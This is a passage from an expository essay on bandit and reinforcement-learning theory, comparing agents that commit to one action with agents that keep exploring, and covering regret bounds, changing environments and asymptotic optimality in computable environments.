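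Zhang and Ying, in *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification*, use a similar signal for an agent that wants to earn while it explores and then commit. If the programmer can supply a positive lower bound on the gap, they fix the length of exploration beforehand, at a number of steps of order log T. Without such a bound, the agent explores until it has pulled one arm somewhat more than log T times as often as each of the others. For a horizon of a million steps that means a ratio of a little over 14. The agent then commits after a number of steps of order log² T, with an error probability of order 1/T. (How much reward agents lose by stopping in this way is a separate matter from how often they are right.)

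### Many machines with unknown gaps

With more than two machines, each inferior machine has its own gap Δ, and the agent knows neither the gaps nor how many machines have gaps of each scale. If it knew roughly how large each gap was, it would need on the order of H·log(1/δ) pulls, where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior machines. Lijie Chen and Jian Li conjectured in 2016 exactly how many more pulls it needs without that knowledge. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto posted a proof in September 2026, in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, and Yao and colleagues posted another the same month.

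The number of pulls needed depends on how H is spread over gaps of different sizes. To measure this spread, we sort the inferior machines into groups whose gaps agree to within a factor of two, and let p be each group's share of H. The *gap entropy* is the sum of p·log(1/p) over the groups. Up to constant factors, the number of pulls needed is H·(log(1/δ) + gap entropy).

In a small case from Yao and colleagues' family of examples, 16 machines have a gap of 1/2, four have a gap of 1/4 and one has a gap of 1/8. Each group contributes 64 to H, so the shares are equal and the gap entropy is log 3, about 1.1. The gap entropy would be zero if all the gaps were on one scale. Aronow and colleagues explain that the extra term comes from dividing the error allowance δ among the groups. With d groups that contribute equally to H, each can have only δ/d, so log(1/δ) becomes log(1/δ) + log d.

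That formula lets the programmer use a different program for each environment, tuned to its gaps, as long as every program keeps its error below δ in every environment. A real agent has to use one program throughout. Both groups construct such a program, which receives only the arms and δ, and show that it needs at most a constant times as many pulls as the tuned programs, plus a term of order (1/g²)·log log(1/g), where g is the smallest gap. With two arms, the gap entropy is zero and the extra term is the one in Farrell's result.

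Aronow and colleagues' program runs in stages, each with a budget of pulls a hundred times larger than the last. Within a stage, the agent compares the machines with increasing accuracy and drops those that are clearly worse. If only one machine remains, the agent names it as the best. If the budget is too small, the agent starts again with the next one. It never needs to know the smallest gap, because some budget will be large enough, but it can't tell in advance which one.

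Both papers are preprints, though Yao and colleagues have checked their main theorems in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. They say that the constants in their upper bounds are large and that they did not try to reduce them. I would therefore read these results, like the ideal program, as showing what is possible in principle. Both papers assume that there is a single best machine and that the agent knows a limit on the noise.

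### When even a small error is too much to promise

The limit on the noise is necessary. Bahadur and Savage (1956) showed in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that without some limit on how extreme the payouts can be, no useful guarantee about a mean is possible, however large the permitted error.

Suppose there are two machines, and the left one always pays half a coin while the right one pays nothing. An agent whose chance of committing to the wrong machine is at most 1 percent must commit to the left machine with probability at least 99 percent, so there is some number n such that it does so within n pulls with probability at least 98 percent. Now give the right machine a jackpot of 200n coins with a chance of 1 in 100n on each pull, which raises its mean to 2 coins. With probability at least 99 percent, the jackpot does not appear in the first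 n pulls, and the agent's records are then the same as before. The agent therefore still commits to the left machine with probability of about 97 percent or more, and loses an average of 1.5 coins on every later pull.

A rule that uses the agent's own data to decide when to stop exploring can't do better than the fixed 576 steps in the earlier jackpot example, because the jackpot's odds are chosen after the rule. The same construction rules out any guarantee that the chance of error is below one half, which an agent could achieve by tossing a coin. Accepting a machine that is only nearly best doesn't help either, since the loss of 1.5 coins could just as easily be a million.

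The original theorem also covers sequential sampling, provided that sampling stops with probability one under every distribution in the class. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) restates it for procedures that take observations one at a time and decide after each, possibly at random, whether to continue. The class must contain distributions with every possible mean, and any mixture of two members must also be a member. The jackpot machine is such a mixture. Best-arm rules don't meet the stopping condition when the machines are equal, but the problem still applies to them, because the two-machine argument requires only that the agent usually commits in the environment without the jackpot.

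Suppose a procedure produces a range of values that contains the true mean with probability at least 95 percent, whatever the distribution. By a corollary in Chen's notes, the range must then contain any given number, however absurd, with probability at least 95 percent. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, also conclude from the theorem that bounded confidence intervals for a mean are impossible without some restriction on the distribution.

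The restriction has to be a specific number that the programmer knows. Knowing only that the variance is finite is not enough, because every machine in the jackpot example has a finite mean and variance. Machines that pay 0 or 1 don't pose this problem, because their description includes the highest possible payout.

### Being right without being able to say so

The agent can still achieve what the computer scientist E. Mark Gold called *identification in the limit* in 1967. Gold was studying how a learner might work out the rules of a language from examples. The learner sees one sentence after another and names a grammar after each. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. The learner does not have to know when it has reached that point.

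In a simple case, the learner knows that a language has finitely many sentences but not how many. It can always guess that the language contains exactly the sentences it has seen so far. Once every sentence has appeared, this guess is correct and stays correct. But the learner can never be sure that it has finished, because the next example might be new.

An agent that keeps pulling both machines and always names the current leader will, with probability one, eventually settle on the better machine. Its answer is correct from the last change of leader onward. The impossibility proof rules out announcing with certainty that this last change has happened, which a learn-then-exploit agent would have to do when it commits to one machine.

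The agent can come closer to announcing that it has learned enough by giving provisional verdicts. It runs a best-arm test with a 1 percent chance of error, reports the winner, then runs a new test on fresh data with a 0.1 percent chance of error, then 0.01 percent, and so on. The expected number of wrong verdicts over its whole life is at most about 0.011. In nearly 99 percent of runs it never gives a wrong verdict, and with probability one it gives only finitely many. Even so, each verdict could be wrong when the agent gives it, and the agent can correct a mistake only because it keeps testing.

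The two kinds of success differ most where Bahadur and Savage's theorem applies. No agent that commits to an answer there can guarantee doing better than a coin toss. But an agent that keeps naming the current leader forever will, with probability one, eventually be right, even about the jackpot machine, because the law of large numbers requires only finite means and not a known limit on the payouts. The first jackpot may take an enormous time to arrive, and the agent will see it only if it keeps going back to the machine that seems to pay nothing.

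## How much does an agent lose by committing to one action?

An agent that commits to one action, with a probability δ of having chosen the wrong one, loses δΔ per step on average from then on, so its regret grows in proportion to time. If δ is 1 percent and the gap Δ is 0.2 coins, the agent loses an average of 0.002 coins per step, or 20 coins over 10,000 steps and two million over a billion.

A smaller δ reduces this loss but lengthens exploration. If payouts are normal with variance 1 and the agent doesn't know the gap, the best test takes about 4·log(1/δ)/Δ² pairs of pulls when δ is small. Each pair loses Δ, because one of its two pulls goes to the worse machine. Over T steps, therefore,

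regret ≈ 4·log(1/δ)/Δ + δΔT.

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = 4/(TΔ²) as the best choice. For a gap of 0.2 the results are:

| Steps | Best δ | Regret with δ = 1% | Regret with the best δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 112 | 112 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 2,100 | 204 |
| 1 billion | 0.00001% | 2 million | 342 |

The agent has to know T to choose δ this way. An agent that commits without knowing T has a fixed chance of choosing the wrong action in each environment, and by the argument about swapped machines, this chance can't be zero in all of them. In any environment where it is positive, regret grows in proportion to time.

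The best δ also depends on the gap, so Garivier and colleagues use a test that becomes less strict as exploration goes on. Their agent commits after n pairs if the two averages differ by more than √(4·log(T/2n)/n), and the logarithm shrinks as n grows. Relaxing the test makes sense because an agent that is still exploring after many pairs probably faces a small gap, and choosing the wrong action then loses little reward.

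### The constants

Garivier and colleagues worked out how small the regret can be for agents that commit and agents that don't. They study two arms with normally distributed payouts of variance 1 and a horizon T that the agent knows. A committing agent alternates between the arms until a stopping time and then plays only one of them. They consider only *uniformly efficient* agents, whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every environment of the class. This excludes policies like "always pull left", which do very badly in half of the environments despite being perfect in the others.

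For large T, the smallest achievable regret is C·log(T)/Δ, where C depends on the type of agent. Garivier and colleagues also simulated one agent of each type 400,000 times, with a gap Δ of 0.2 and horizons T up to 50,000. If regret followed the formula exactly, plotting Δ times the regret against log T would give a straight line with slope C.

| Agent | Knows the gap? | C | Slope in simulation |
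|---|---|---|---|
| Explores for a fixed length, then commits | no | none works | – |
| Stops on its data, then commits | no | 4 | 2.98 |
| Never commits | no | 2 | 1.59 |
| Explores for a fixed length, then commits | yes | 4 | 3.65 |
| Stops on its data, then commits | yes | 1 | 1.03 |
| Never commits | yes | 1/2 | 0.77 |

In the long run, the best rule that commits to one action loses twice as much as the best rule that never commits, whether or not the agent knows the gap between the actions' average rewards.

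For 10,000 steps and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives a regret of about 184 coins for an agent that commits and 92 for one that never does, if neither knows the gap. If both know it, the figures are 46 and 23. These figures include only the leading terms and are rough at this horizon. The earlier table's estimate of 112 coins, for example, is well below 184. Garivier and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite horizons, but the constants in its smaller terms are so large that here it exceeds 2,000 coins, the loss from pulling the worse machine every time.

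The simulation is more informative at this scale. The slopes differ from the predicted constants but fall in nearly the predicted order. When the agents don't know the gap, the committing agent's slope is 1.9 times that of the agent that never commits. But the committing agent does very well on short horizons. Garivier and colleagues report that the other agents begin to beat it only when TΔ² is much larger than 10, or well over 250 steps at this gap.

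When the gap is known, exploring for a fixed length leads to four times as much regret as using a stopping rule, because Wald's sequential test needs on average only a quarter as many pairs for the same error probability. Shortening the fixed length doesn't help, since exploring for half as long raises the regret from the order of log T to nearly the order of √T. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) rederives these constants and explains the factor of four. Each pair of pulls adds Δ² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two environments, but the error of a fixed-size test depends on the Chernoff information, which grows by only Δ²/4 per pair.

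### Exploring without committing

The oldest alternative to committing is Robbins's 1952 rule for two coins. The player reserves two infinite, increasingly sparse lists of steps in advance, one for each coin. On a reserved step, the player tosses the assigned coin regardless of earlier results. On every other step, the player tosses the coin with the higher average so far. Both averages converge to their true values because each coin is tossed infinitely often. Because reserved steps become ever rarer, the average loss per step from them becomes negligible in the long run.

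Robbins's rule doesn't specify how rare the reserved steps should be. The earlier agent returned to the worse-looking machine at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, or only about 20 times in a million steps. If payouts are normal with a gap of 0.2, the average of 20 pulls from the better machine falls below the worse machine's true mean 19 percent of the time, so an agent that starts unluckily may stay with the wrong machine for a very long time. An agent that returns at every perfect square instead makes 1,000 such pulls in a million steps, which is ample, and they cost 200 coins. But over a billion steps its returns cost about 6,300 coins, although 207 would be enough according to the formula for agents that never commit.

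The right frequency, like the right length of exploration, depends on the gap. But a bad schedule, unlike a bad length, never makes a mistake permanent.

Upper confidence bounds remove the schedule. One version, which Garivier and colleagues analyse and trace to work by Tze Leung Lai in 1987, runs as follows:

1. Pull each arm once.
2. For each arm, take its average so far and add an allowance of √(2·log(T/N)/N), where N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm.
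3. Pull the arm with the higher total, update its average and its N, and go back to step 2.

Suppose T is 10,000, and after 1,000 steps the left machine has averaged 0.6 coins over 900 pulls and the right one 0.4 over 100. The allowances are 0.07 and 0.30, so the totals are 0.67 and 0.70, and the agent pulls the right machine despite its lower average. The right machine's allowance shrinks with each pull. If it keeps averaging 0.4, its total falls below the left machine's after 19 more pulls, and the agent switches back. If the right machine had merely been unlucky in its first 100 pulls, its average would have risen during the extra pulls and the agent would have stayed with it.

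If both averages match the true means, the agent pulls the right-hand machine about 195 times in 10,000 steps. It doesn't need to know the gap between the means, because it keeps trying a machine until the allowance is smaller than the observed difference.

An agent that doesn't know T can use √(2·log(t)/N) as the allowance, where t is the current step. An arm's allowance then grows slowly while the agent isn't pulling it, so the agent always returns to it eventually. With a gap of 0.2, the agent pulls the worse arm about 50·log t times in its first t steps, or about 115 more times for every tenfold increase in t.

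### Why exploration never ends

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no policy can manage with much less exploration than this. Under every uniformly efficient policy, the average number of pulls of the worse arm is at least about

2·log(T)/Δ²

when T is large and payouts are normal with variance 1. Each of these pulls costs Δ, which gives the regret of 2·log(T)/Δ in the table.

The proof compares the true environment, where the left machine is better by Δ, with a second one where the left machine is unchanged but the right one pays slightly more than the left. Only pulls of the right machine can distinguish the two environments, and each adds about Δ²/2 to the divergence between them. An agent that rarely pulls the right machine will therefore often see the same records in both environments, and in the second it will neglect the better machine for most of its T steps. To keep its regret low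 in the second environment, the agent has to reduce the chance of this neglect to roughly 1/T. That requires a divergence of about log T, which takes about 2·log(T)/Δ² pulls of the right machine.

For other payout distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two machines replaces Δ²/2. For the original slot machines, which pay on 60 and 50 percent of pulls, it is about 0.0204. Over a million steps, the bound is about 677 pulls of the right-hand machine, at a cost of 68 coins. The agent that pulled each machine 100 times and then committed lost about 7,700 coins on average over the same million steps.

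Because log T grows without limit, an agent that runs forever with a uniformly efficient policy never finishes exploring. The argument about swapped machines leads to the same conclusion. Knowing the gap reduces exploration by a factor of four but doesn't end it. However, an agent that knows the mean payout of the best arm can keep its total regret bounded.

### Where the factor of two comes from

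A committing agent that doesn't know the gap Δ has to rule out the closer environment described earlier, where both means are near the midpoint of the true ones. Each pair of pulls, one of each machine, adds only Δ²/4 to the divergence. The divergence has to reach log(T), which takes 4·log(T)/Δ² pairs, so the agent pulls the worse machine that many times.

This alternative does not hinder an agent that never commits. The agent pulls the better machine on almost every step without losing reward, so it learns that machine's mean almost exactly. The only significant uncertainty is in the average of the worse machine. The difference between an average of n pulls and a known value has variance 1/n, compared with 2/n for the difference between two such averages, so the agent needs only half as many pulls of the worse machine.

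A committing agent also pulls its chosen machine thousands of times, but it can no longer act on what it observes. In a review of the work published by NIPS (2016), a machine-learning conference, an anonymous reviewer wrote that the agent would benefit from being able to switch back if later observations suggest that the chosen machine is bad.

With more than two arms, the disadvantage of committing can be smaller. Garivier and colleagues consider K arms of which all but one are equally bad, and an agent that explores in the most efficient way to find the best arm, then commits to it. Its regret is at most about 1 + 1/√(K−1) times the Lai–Robbins bound. This factor is 2 for two arms, 1.5 for five and 1.25 for 17. While exploring, the agent pulls the best arm √(K−1) times as often as each of the others, so it knows that arm's mean relatively well when it commits. They conjecture that the factor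 returns to nearly 2 when two arms are far better than the rest.

The factor of two for two arms also depends on the agent sampling both equally. Garivier and colleagues point out that without this condition, an agent could explore by upper confidence bounds, set its stopping time to infinity, and formally count as a committing agent. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* makes the same point. Garivier and colleagues dismiss the example as artificial, because sampling equally is the best way to find the better of two arms with normally distributed rewards, and an agent that never stops exploring does not really commit.

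Zhang and Ying turned this idea into an algorithm. Their agent explores by upper confidence bounds, commits after order log² T steps, and has a long-run regret of 2·log(T)/Δ. So an agent that knows T can commit without losing the factor of two, provided its exploration already favours the better arm.

Zhang and Ying proved that an agent that doesn't know the gap must explore for more than the order of log T steps to achieve both an error probability of order 1/T and regret very close to 2·log(T)/Δ. To keep its regret within the order of √(log T) of that figure, as their agent does, it must explore for at least the order of (log T)^1.5 steps. They leave open whether any agent can stop that early.

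Zhang and Ying simulated two normal arms with a gap of 0.5. Both versions of their agent stopped exploring after about 1,000 of a million steps and ended with less regret than a standard upper-confidence-bound agent. The version that knew a lower bound on the gap lost about 20 percent less. Zhang and Ying call the standard agent's continued exploration "over-exploration" and suggest that it can do harm. Their criticism is fair when the horizon is known, but an agent that didn't know the horizon would have no safe time to stop exploring.

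The NIPS reviewers disagreed about how much a factor of two matters. One noted that adapting improves only constant factors but considered these important in practice, while another saw little practical significance in the paper. For an agent that knows T, the factor is a modest loss in exchange for a simpler design. By comparison, using a fixed 1 percent error over a million steps multiplied the regret by ten in the earlier example, and that ratio grows with the horizon.

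### Committing provisionally

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, show that an agent with separate phases can also reach the best constants. With two arms, it has four phases:

1. It explores both arms evenly until one is ahead by a set margin.
2. It plays only the leader for a while.
3. It plays only the other arm, until that arm's new average is clearly above or below the leader's.
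4. It commits to whichever arm has the higher average.

By the third phase, the agent has pulled the leader so many times that it can treat the leader's average as nearly exact. The sampling error then comes from one arm instead of two, which removes the factor of two. As T grows, the regret approaches 2·log(T)/Δ if the gap is unknown and log(T)/(2Δ) if it is known.

An agent that commits to one action rarely has to look at its results, which is an advantage over upper confidence bounds. An upper-confidence-bound agent needs the outcome of each pull before it can choose the next, which is impractical in a clinical trial where outcomes take months. Jin and colleagues give a version for two arms that collects its results in batches and needs only a constant number of batches on average, however long the horizon is.

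The agent still has to know the horizon T, and its guarantees may hold only for very long horizons. In the workshop version of *Double Explore-then-Commit*, the provisional phase for an unknown gap lasts until step log² T, which is only step 191 for a horizon of a million. The regret bound holds only if log² T is more than 8·log(TΔ²)/Δ². With a gap Δ of 0.5, the horizon must exceed about 10¹³ steps, and with a gap of 0.2, about 10⁸⁵. The agent might do well over shorter horizons, but its regret was unsatisfactorily high in Zhang and Ying's simulation, which used a gap of 0.5 and a million steps.

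If the provisional phase is extended to the whole horizon, the agent has good guarantees for every gap but never reaches the third phase, so it commits only once and its constant is again 4. The workshop version left open whether an agent of this kind could reach the constant of 2 without giving up those guarantees. In the full paper, Jin and colleagues describe a variant for two arms that does.

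### When the horizon is unknown

Often nobody knows in advance how long the agent will play. A website's owner, for example, doesn't know how many visitors the site will have. An agent can still use a program that requires the horizon T by guessing a value for T. It runs the program with a short horizon, and if it is still playing when that horizon ends, it discards its records and starts again with a longer one. This is called the *doubling trick*. *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Besson and Kaufmann, 2018) traces it to a 1995 paper by Auer and colleagues.

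Besson and Kaufmann found that the best way for an agent to lengthen its guesses of the horizon depends on which regret guarantee it must keep. If each horizon is twice the last, a worst-case regret bound of order √T keeps its order but becomes about 3.4 times as large. A regret of order log T grows to at least the order of (log T)². In a million steps, the agent starts about 20 times and explores again each time. The logarithms of the successive horizons add up to about 130, compared with 14 for a single run of a million steps, so the regret is nearly ten times as large.

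To keep regret of order log T, the agent can square its guessed horizon at each restart, for example 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then 4.3 billion. The logarithm doubles each time, so the last run accounts for about half of the total, and the regret is at most about four times that of an agent that knew T. But the guesses can be far too long, so an agent that has played 70,000 steps explores as though it had billions left. Besson and Kaufmann could not show that squaring preserves the √T guarantee. The upper bound they prove grows in proportion to T, which guarantees nothing, though they suspect that the actual regret is lower.

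They also tested the methods on nine arms over 45,678 steps, with a first guess of 200 for the horizon. Doubling the horizon restarted the agent too often and gave poor results. Squaring it restarted the agent at steps 200 and 40,000. On arms with rewards of 0 or 1, this agent did as well between the restarts as one that knew T, but its regret rose visibly after step 40,000, when it discarded its records. Keeping the records at each restart worked better in their experiments, but they could not prove a guarantee for it, and only some algorithms allow it.

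Restarting with squared horizons raises the constant for the best committing rule for an unknown gap from 4 to as much as 16. An upper-confidence-bound agent that uses the current step t instead of the horizon T needs no restarts and reaches a constant of 2. With restarts, each commitment lasts only until the current horizon ends, so there is no final phase, as with Baños's ever-longer blocks of play.

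Restarting is still useful when no simpler method is available. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2025) applies it to arms whose rewards rise as the agent pulls them. With k arms, the agent first assumes a horizon of 4k steps. It spends half of them estimating how much reward the best arm could yield over that horizon and the other half exploiting the estimate, then doubles the horizon and repeats. The agent has to estimate again each time because an arm that yields little over 100 steps may be the best one over 10,000. The guarantee is much weaker than for ordinary bandits. The agent is sure of less than 1/2,048 of the best possible total reward, and this fraction shrinks as the number of arms grows.

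## Can any agent become optimal when the environment may change or respond?

So far each machine's odds have stayed fixed, so an agent that keeps pulling both machines eventually ranks them correctly. If the odds can change, a correct ranking can become wrong. Suppose the left machine pays nothing and the right one pays a coin on every pull. The agent pulls each machine 100 times and commits to the right one, but the machines swap payouts on the next step. Over 1,000 steps, the agent loses 100 coins while exploring and 800 after committing, compared with always pulling the currently better machine.

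*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) uses an example of this kind to show that a single change can make such an agent lose at least T − m coins, where m is the number of times it explores each machine. Exploring for longer doesn't solve the problem, because with two machines m can be at most T/2, so the agent can always lose at least half of what it could have earned. A stopping time doesn't help either, because whenever the agent commits, there is an environment in which the machines swap one step later.

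In this example the agent could protect itself by watching its rewards and exploring again when they fall. But suppose the right machine keeps paying one coin while the left one starts to pay two. The agent's rewards stay the same, so it can discover the improvement only by pulling the left machine from time to time, for as long as a change is possible.

### How often to check the other machine

The original slot machines pay on 60 and 50 percent of pulls. An agent that explores as little as Lai and Robbins's bound allows pulls the right-hand machine about 677 times in a million steps, or about seven times in every 10,000 if it spreads these pulls evenly. If the right-hand machine pays on 70 percent of pulls for 10,000 steps and then returns to 50 percent, the agent can expect about five payouts from its seven pulls instead of three or four, which is too small a difference to act on. It earns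 about 1,000 fewer coins in that stretch than it would by playing the right-hand machine throughout, while its exploration over the whole million steps costs only 68 coins.

Garivier and Moulines (2008) proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that every policy faces a trade-off between regret in a fixed environment and regret in a changing one. If an agent pulls the worse machine N times in T steps, then during some stretch of roughly T/N steps it pulls that machine too rarely to notice if it has become the better one. The agent therefore loses an amount proportional to N if nothing changes, and an amount proportional to T/N if the machine improves during that stretch. Whatever N is, at least one of these losses is of order √T or more. An agent whose regret grows only like log T in a fixed environment can lose on the order of T/log T in one with two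 changes, because it so rarely pulls the machine that seemed worse.

Checking often enough doesn't help much if the agent gives old results the same weight as new ones. Garivier and Moulines simulated three machines over 10,000 steps. Throughout, the first paid on 50 percent of pulls and the second on 30 percent. The third paid on 40 percent, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid on 90 percent. A standard upper-confidence-bound agent detected the improvement quickly, because it had pulled the third machine rarely and its allowance for uncertainty was still large. But after step 5,000 it took a very long time to go back to the first machine. It had seen so many payouts at the 90 percent rate that it took thousands more pulls to bring the third machine's average down.

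Mendelson and Tadmor call this effect *belief inertia*, and show that it also defeats an agent that explores at random with a constant probability ε and otherwise pulls the machine with the best average. In their example, one machine always pays half a coin, while another pays nothing for the first half of the game and one coin afterwards. The second machine's average can't pass one half until it has paid as many times as it earlier paid nothing. If ε is small, the agent rarely pulls the second machine, so reaching that point takes a long time. If ε is large, the agent wastes many pulls on exploration. For every ε, some environment with at most one change costs the agent at least T/8.

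The natural remedy is to forget old results. Garivier and Moulines's *sliding-window* agent computes its averages and allowances from only its most recent pulls. If the programmer knows both T and the number of changes, they can choose a window that keeps the agent's regret within a factor of about √(log T) of the √T limit, for any fixed set of gaps. For a million steps with one change and payouts between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines's formula gives a window of about 7,400 steps. So the agent again needs a number that depends on facts about the environment it hasn't learned yet. If changes keep coming at a constant rate, the bound on its regret grows in proportion to T, because the agent has to start learning again after each change.

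A window has a further drawback if the gap between the machines can be arbitrarily small. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that with at most one change, the worst-case regret of the standard sliding-window agent is at least of order T^(2/3), whatever the length of its window. With a short window, the agent keeps discarding the results that show which of two similar machines is better, and has to learn it again. With a long one, it relies on outdated results after a change. Other policies do better in this setting. EXP3.S, a randomised policy that favours machines that have done well but always keeps some chance of playing each one, has regret of order √(T·log T) for a fixed number of machines. But it has to explore for ever, and tuning it requires knowing the number of changes in advance.

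### Optimality in every computable environment

The machines described so far change regardless of what the agent does. In general, though, the next reward can depend on everything the agent has done. This is true of chess, and of a skill that is rewarded only after long practice. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could become optimal in every such environment whose responses a computer program could produce. For simplicity, they left out chance, so the same actions always lead to the same observations and rewards. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Assuming that the physical world is computable, they regard computable environments, with or without chance, as essentially the largest class worth considering.

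The agent's *value* at step t is its discounted future reward, scaled so that it also lies between 0 and 1. With a constant discount factor γ, which is called geometric discounting,

V = (1 − γ)·(r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …).

Let V be the agent's value, scaled so that an agent earning ½ at every step has a value of ½, and let V\* be the highest value any policy could reach from the same history. Strong asymptotic optimality means that V\* − V converges to zero in every environment of the class. Weak asymptotic optimality means that the average of V\* − V over the first n steps converges to zero in every such environment as n grows. Both compare the agent with the best it can still do, so an agent that has permanently ruined its prospects can count as optimal.

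Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the whole class. They define a policy as a rule that picks one action after every history, without randomness.

Their proof uses two environments with two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up always gives a reward of ½ and down always gives 0, so the best policy is to go up at every step. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. If the agent goes down 29 times in a row, its value at the start of that run is at most 0.5 × 0.99²⁹, or about 0.374, even if it always goes up afterwards. A strongly optimal agent's value must converge to 0.5, so it can make only finitely many such runs. Let S be a step after the last one.

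The second environment is the same as the first until step S. From then on, up still gives a reward of ½ and down still gives 0, except that the 29th consecutive down and every later down give 1. An agent that went down at every step from S onwards would receive 0 for 28 steps and 1 at every step after that, which has a value of 0.99²⁸, or about 0.755.

The agent never finds this out. It makes no run of 29 after step S in the first environment, so it receives the same rewards and takes the same actions in the second. Its value stays at or below 0.5 forever, although 0.755 is available at every step.

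This argument resembles the earlier one about swapped machines, but here the records are noiseless and remain identical in both environments forever. The agent knows the exact reward it received each time it took an action, but it never tries the sequence of actions that would distinguish the two environments.

The argument also holds if nobody can calculate S, because the second environment is a short program with the number S written into it, and that program exists whatever S is. The theorem therefore covers even policies that no computer could carry out.

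With geometric discounting, a single down would be enough for the proof. Going down once lowers the agent's value at that step by at least 0.005, so a strongly optimal agent has to stop going down altogether. The proof needs the longer run for other discount functions, under which the weight of a single step can shrink to almost nothing over time.

### What happens under the weaker standard

An agent that has to be optimal only on average can handle both of these environments. It can try a run of 29 downs at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, and switch to down permanently if a run ever produces a reward. These runs take up a vanishing share of its time. But Lattimore and Hutter show that no computable policy of the kind they consider can meet even this weaker standard.

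The environment that defeats such a policy contains a copy of the agent's program. At every step it runs the copy to predict the agent's action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the opposite one. The agent therefore always gets 0, even though a reward of 1 was available at every step. The ideal program described at the beginning is vulnerable to the same attack if it gets its "random" actions from a pseudo-random number generator with a fixed seed, because the environment can contain the same generator and seed.

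Lattimore and Hutter don't find this result especially troubling, because the environment has to be about as complex as the agent and built to oppose it, and the world doesn't generally seem to be like that. They add that the difficulty could be real if the environment is itself a learning agent, since each side might then need to become more complex than the other without limit. Their reading seems right, since the result rules out a guarantee for every environment but shows little about how an agent would do in most of them.

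Under some ways of discounting, no policy can be even weakly optimal, including policies that no computer could run. Lattimore and Hutter's example gives step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)). An agent with these weights looks further ahead as it ages. At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies on the next 1,000 steps, and at step one million, half lies on the next million. Lattimore and Hutter consider a growing horizon reasonable, and note that people generally become less short-sighted as they get older.

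To unlock the hidden reward, the agent must go down at every step from some step t until step 2t. Going up gives a reward of ½. Going down gives ¼, or 1 once the agent has completed such a run late enough in its life. Each attempt takes up half of the agent's life so far, so if it made infinitely many attempts in an environment with no hidden reward, its average value would repeatedly fall noticeably below ½. A weakly optimal agent must therefore stop after finitely many attempts, and it misses the hidden reward in an environment where only later attempts succeed. Its value there is at most 0.5, while going down forever would give at least 0.625.

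Geometric discounting avoids this problem because the agent's horizon stays the same length. Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy for this case that is weakly optimal with probability one:

1. List all the environments in the class in some order.
2. At each step, find the first environment on the list that agrees with everything seen so far, and follow the best policy for it.
3. At step t, start a burst of exploration with probability 1/t. During a burst, toss a fair coin for each action, and continue for about log t steps.

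In a million steps the agent makes about 14 bursts, and by the end they last about 14 steps each. It spends only about a hundred steps exploring in total. The bursts become rarer, so their effect on the average disappears, but they also become longer, so that they eventually exceed any fixed number of steps that a hidden reward might require. (The policy uses coin tosses, but Lattimore and Hutter say that suitably random fixed sequences can replace them.)

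"Eventually" can be a very long time. An agent that relied on these coin tosses alone to find a run of 29 downs would typically need a number of steps with more than 10,000 digits. No computer can run the policy either, because no program can always find the first environment on the list that fits the data. Lattimore and Hutter note that the policy becomes computable, given a source of random numbers, for smaller classes whose members a program can list, such as the class of environments with finitely many states, fixed transitions between them and rational rewards.

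### When the list of environments is finite

With a finite list of deterministic environments, an agent can meet even the strong standard without randomizing its actions. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that always assumes it is in the most rewarding environment that still fits its records. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts the assumption, then rules that environment out and moves to the next most rewarding one. Because the list is finite, the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the agent receives all the reward it expects, which is at least as much as any policy could earn in the true environment, so it acts optimally at every step.

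If the list contains only the two up-and-down environments and S is known, the agent goes up until step S and then tries one run of 29 downs. If the 29th down gives no reward, it goes up forever. This learn-then-exploit agent works perfectly because the programmer has told it when and how to explore.

The method breaks down if S could be any number. Suppose the agent is in the first environment, where down never pays, and has just completed 29 downs without a reward. That rules out every environment in which the reward became available by the start of the run, but not one in which it became available a step later, where the next down would pay 1. The optimistic agent therefore keeps choosing down forever and earns nothing. Giving up at some point would be sensible, but by the first theorem, no rule for giving up is right for every S.

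### How a randomised agent escapes the proof

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, prove that an agent they call Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability one in all computable environments, including those that involve chance. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which is about deterministic policies, because Inq uses randomness to choose its actions.

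A simpler agent goes down at step t with probability t^(−1/29) and otherwise goes up, until going down gives a reward of 1, after which it always goes down. In the first environment, the probability of going down shrinks towards zero, so the agent's value converges to 0.5, as the strong standard requires. But the chance that the next 29 actions are all down is about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so with probability one the agent keeps making runs of 29 down actions for ever. In the second environment, it therefore finds the hidden reward, whatever S is.

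The proof fails for this agent at the claim that the runs must stop. When an agent that doesn't toss coins is about to make a run of 29, its value is already low because the 29 zeros are certain. For an agent that tosses a coin at every step, value is an average over the tosses it has yet to make. A run is always unlikely, so the average stays close to 0.5 even though runs happen infinitely often. Lattimore and Hutter's remark that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring therefore doesn't hold for policies that use chance. Only the *probability* of exploring has to vanish, as with the policies described earlier that are greedy in the limit.

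The agent also has to toss a new coin at each step. If it tossed a single coin for a whole run, then after the first down it would face 28 certain zeros, and its value would drop to about 0.377. This would happen infinitely often, so the agent would fail the strong standard.

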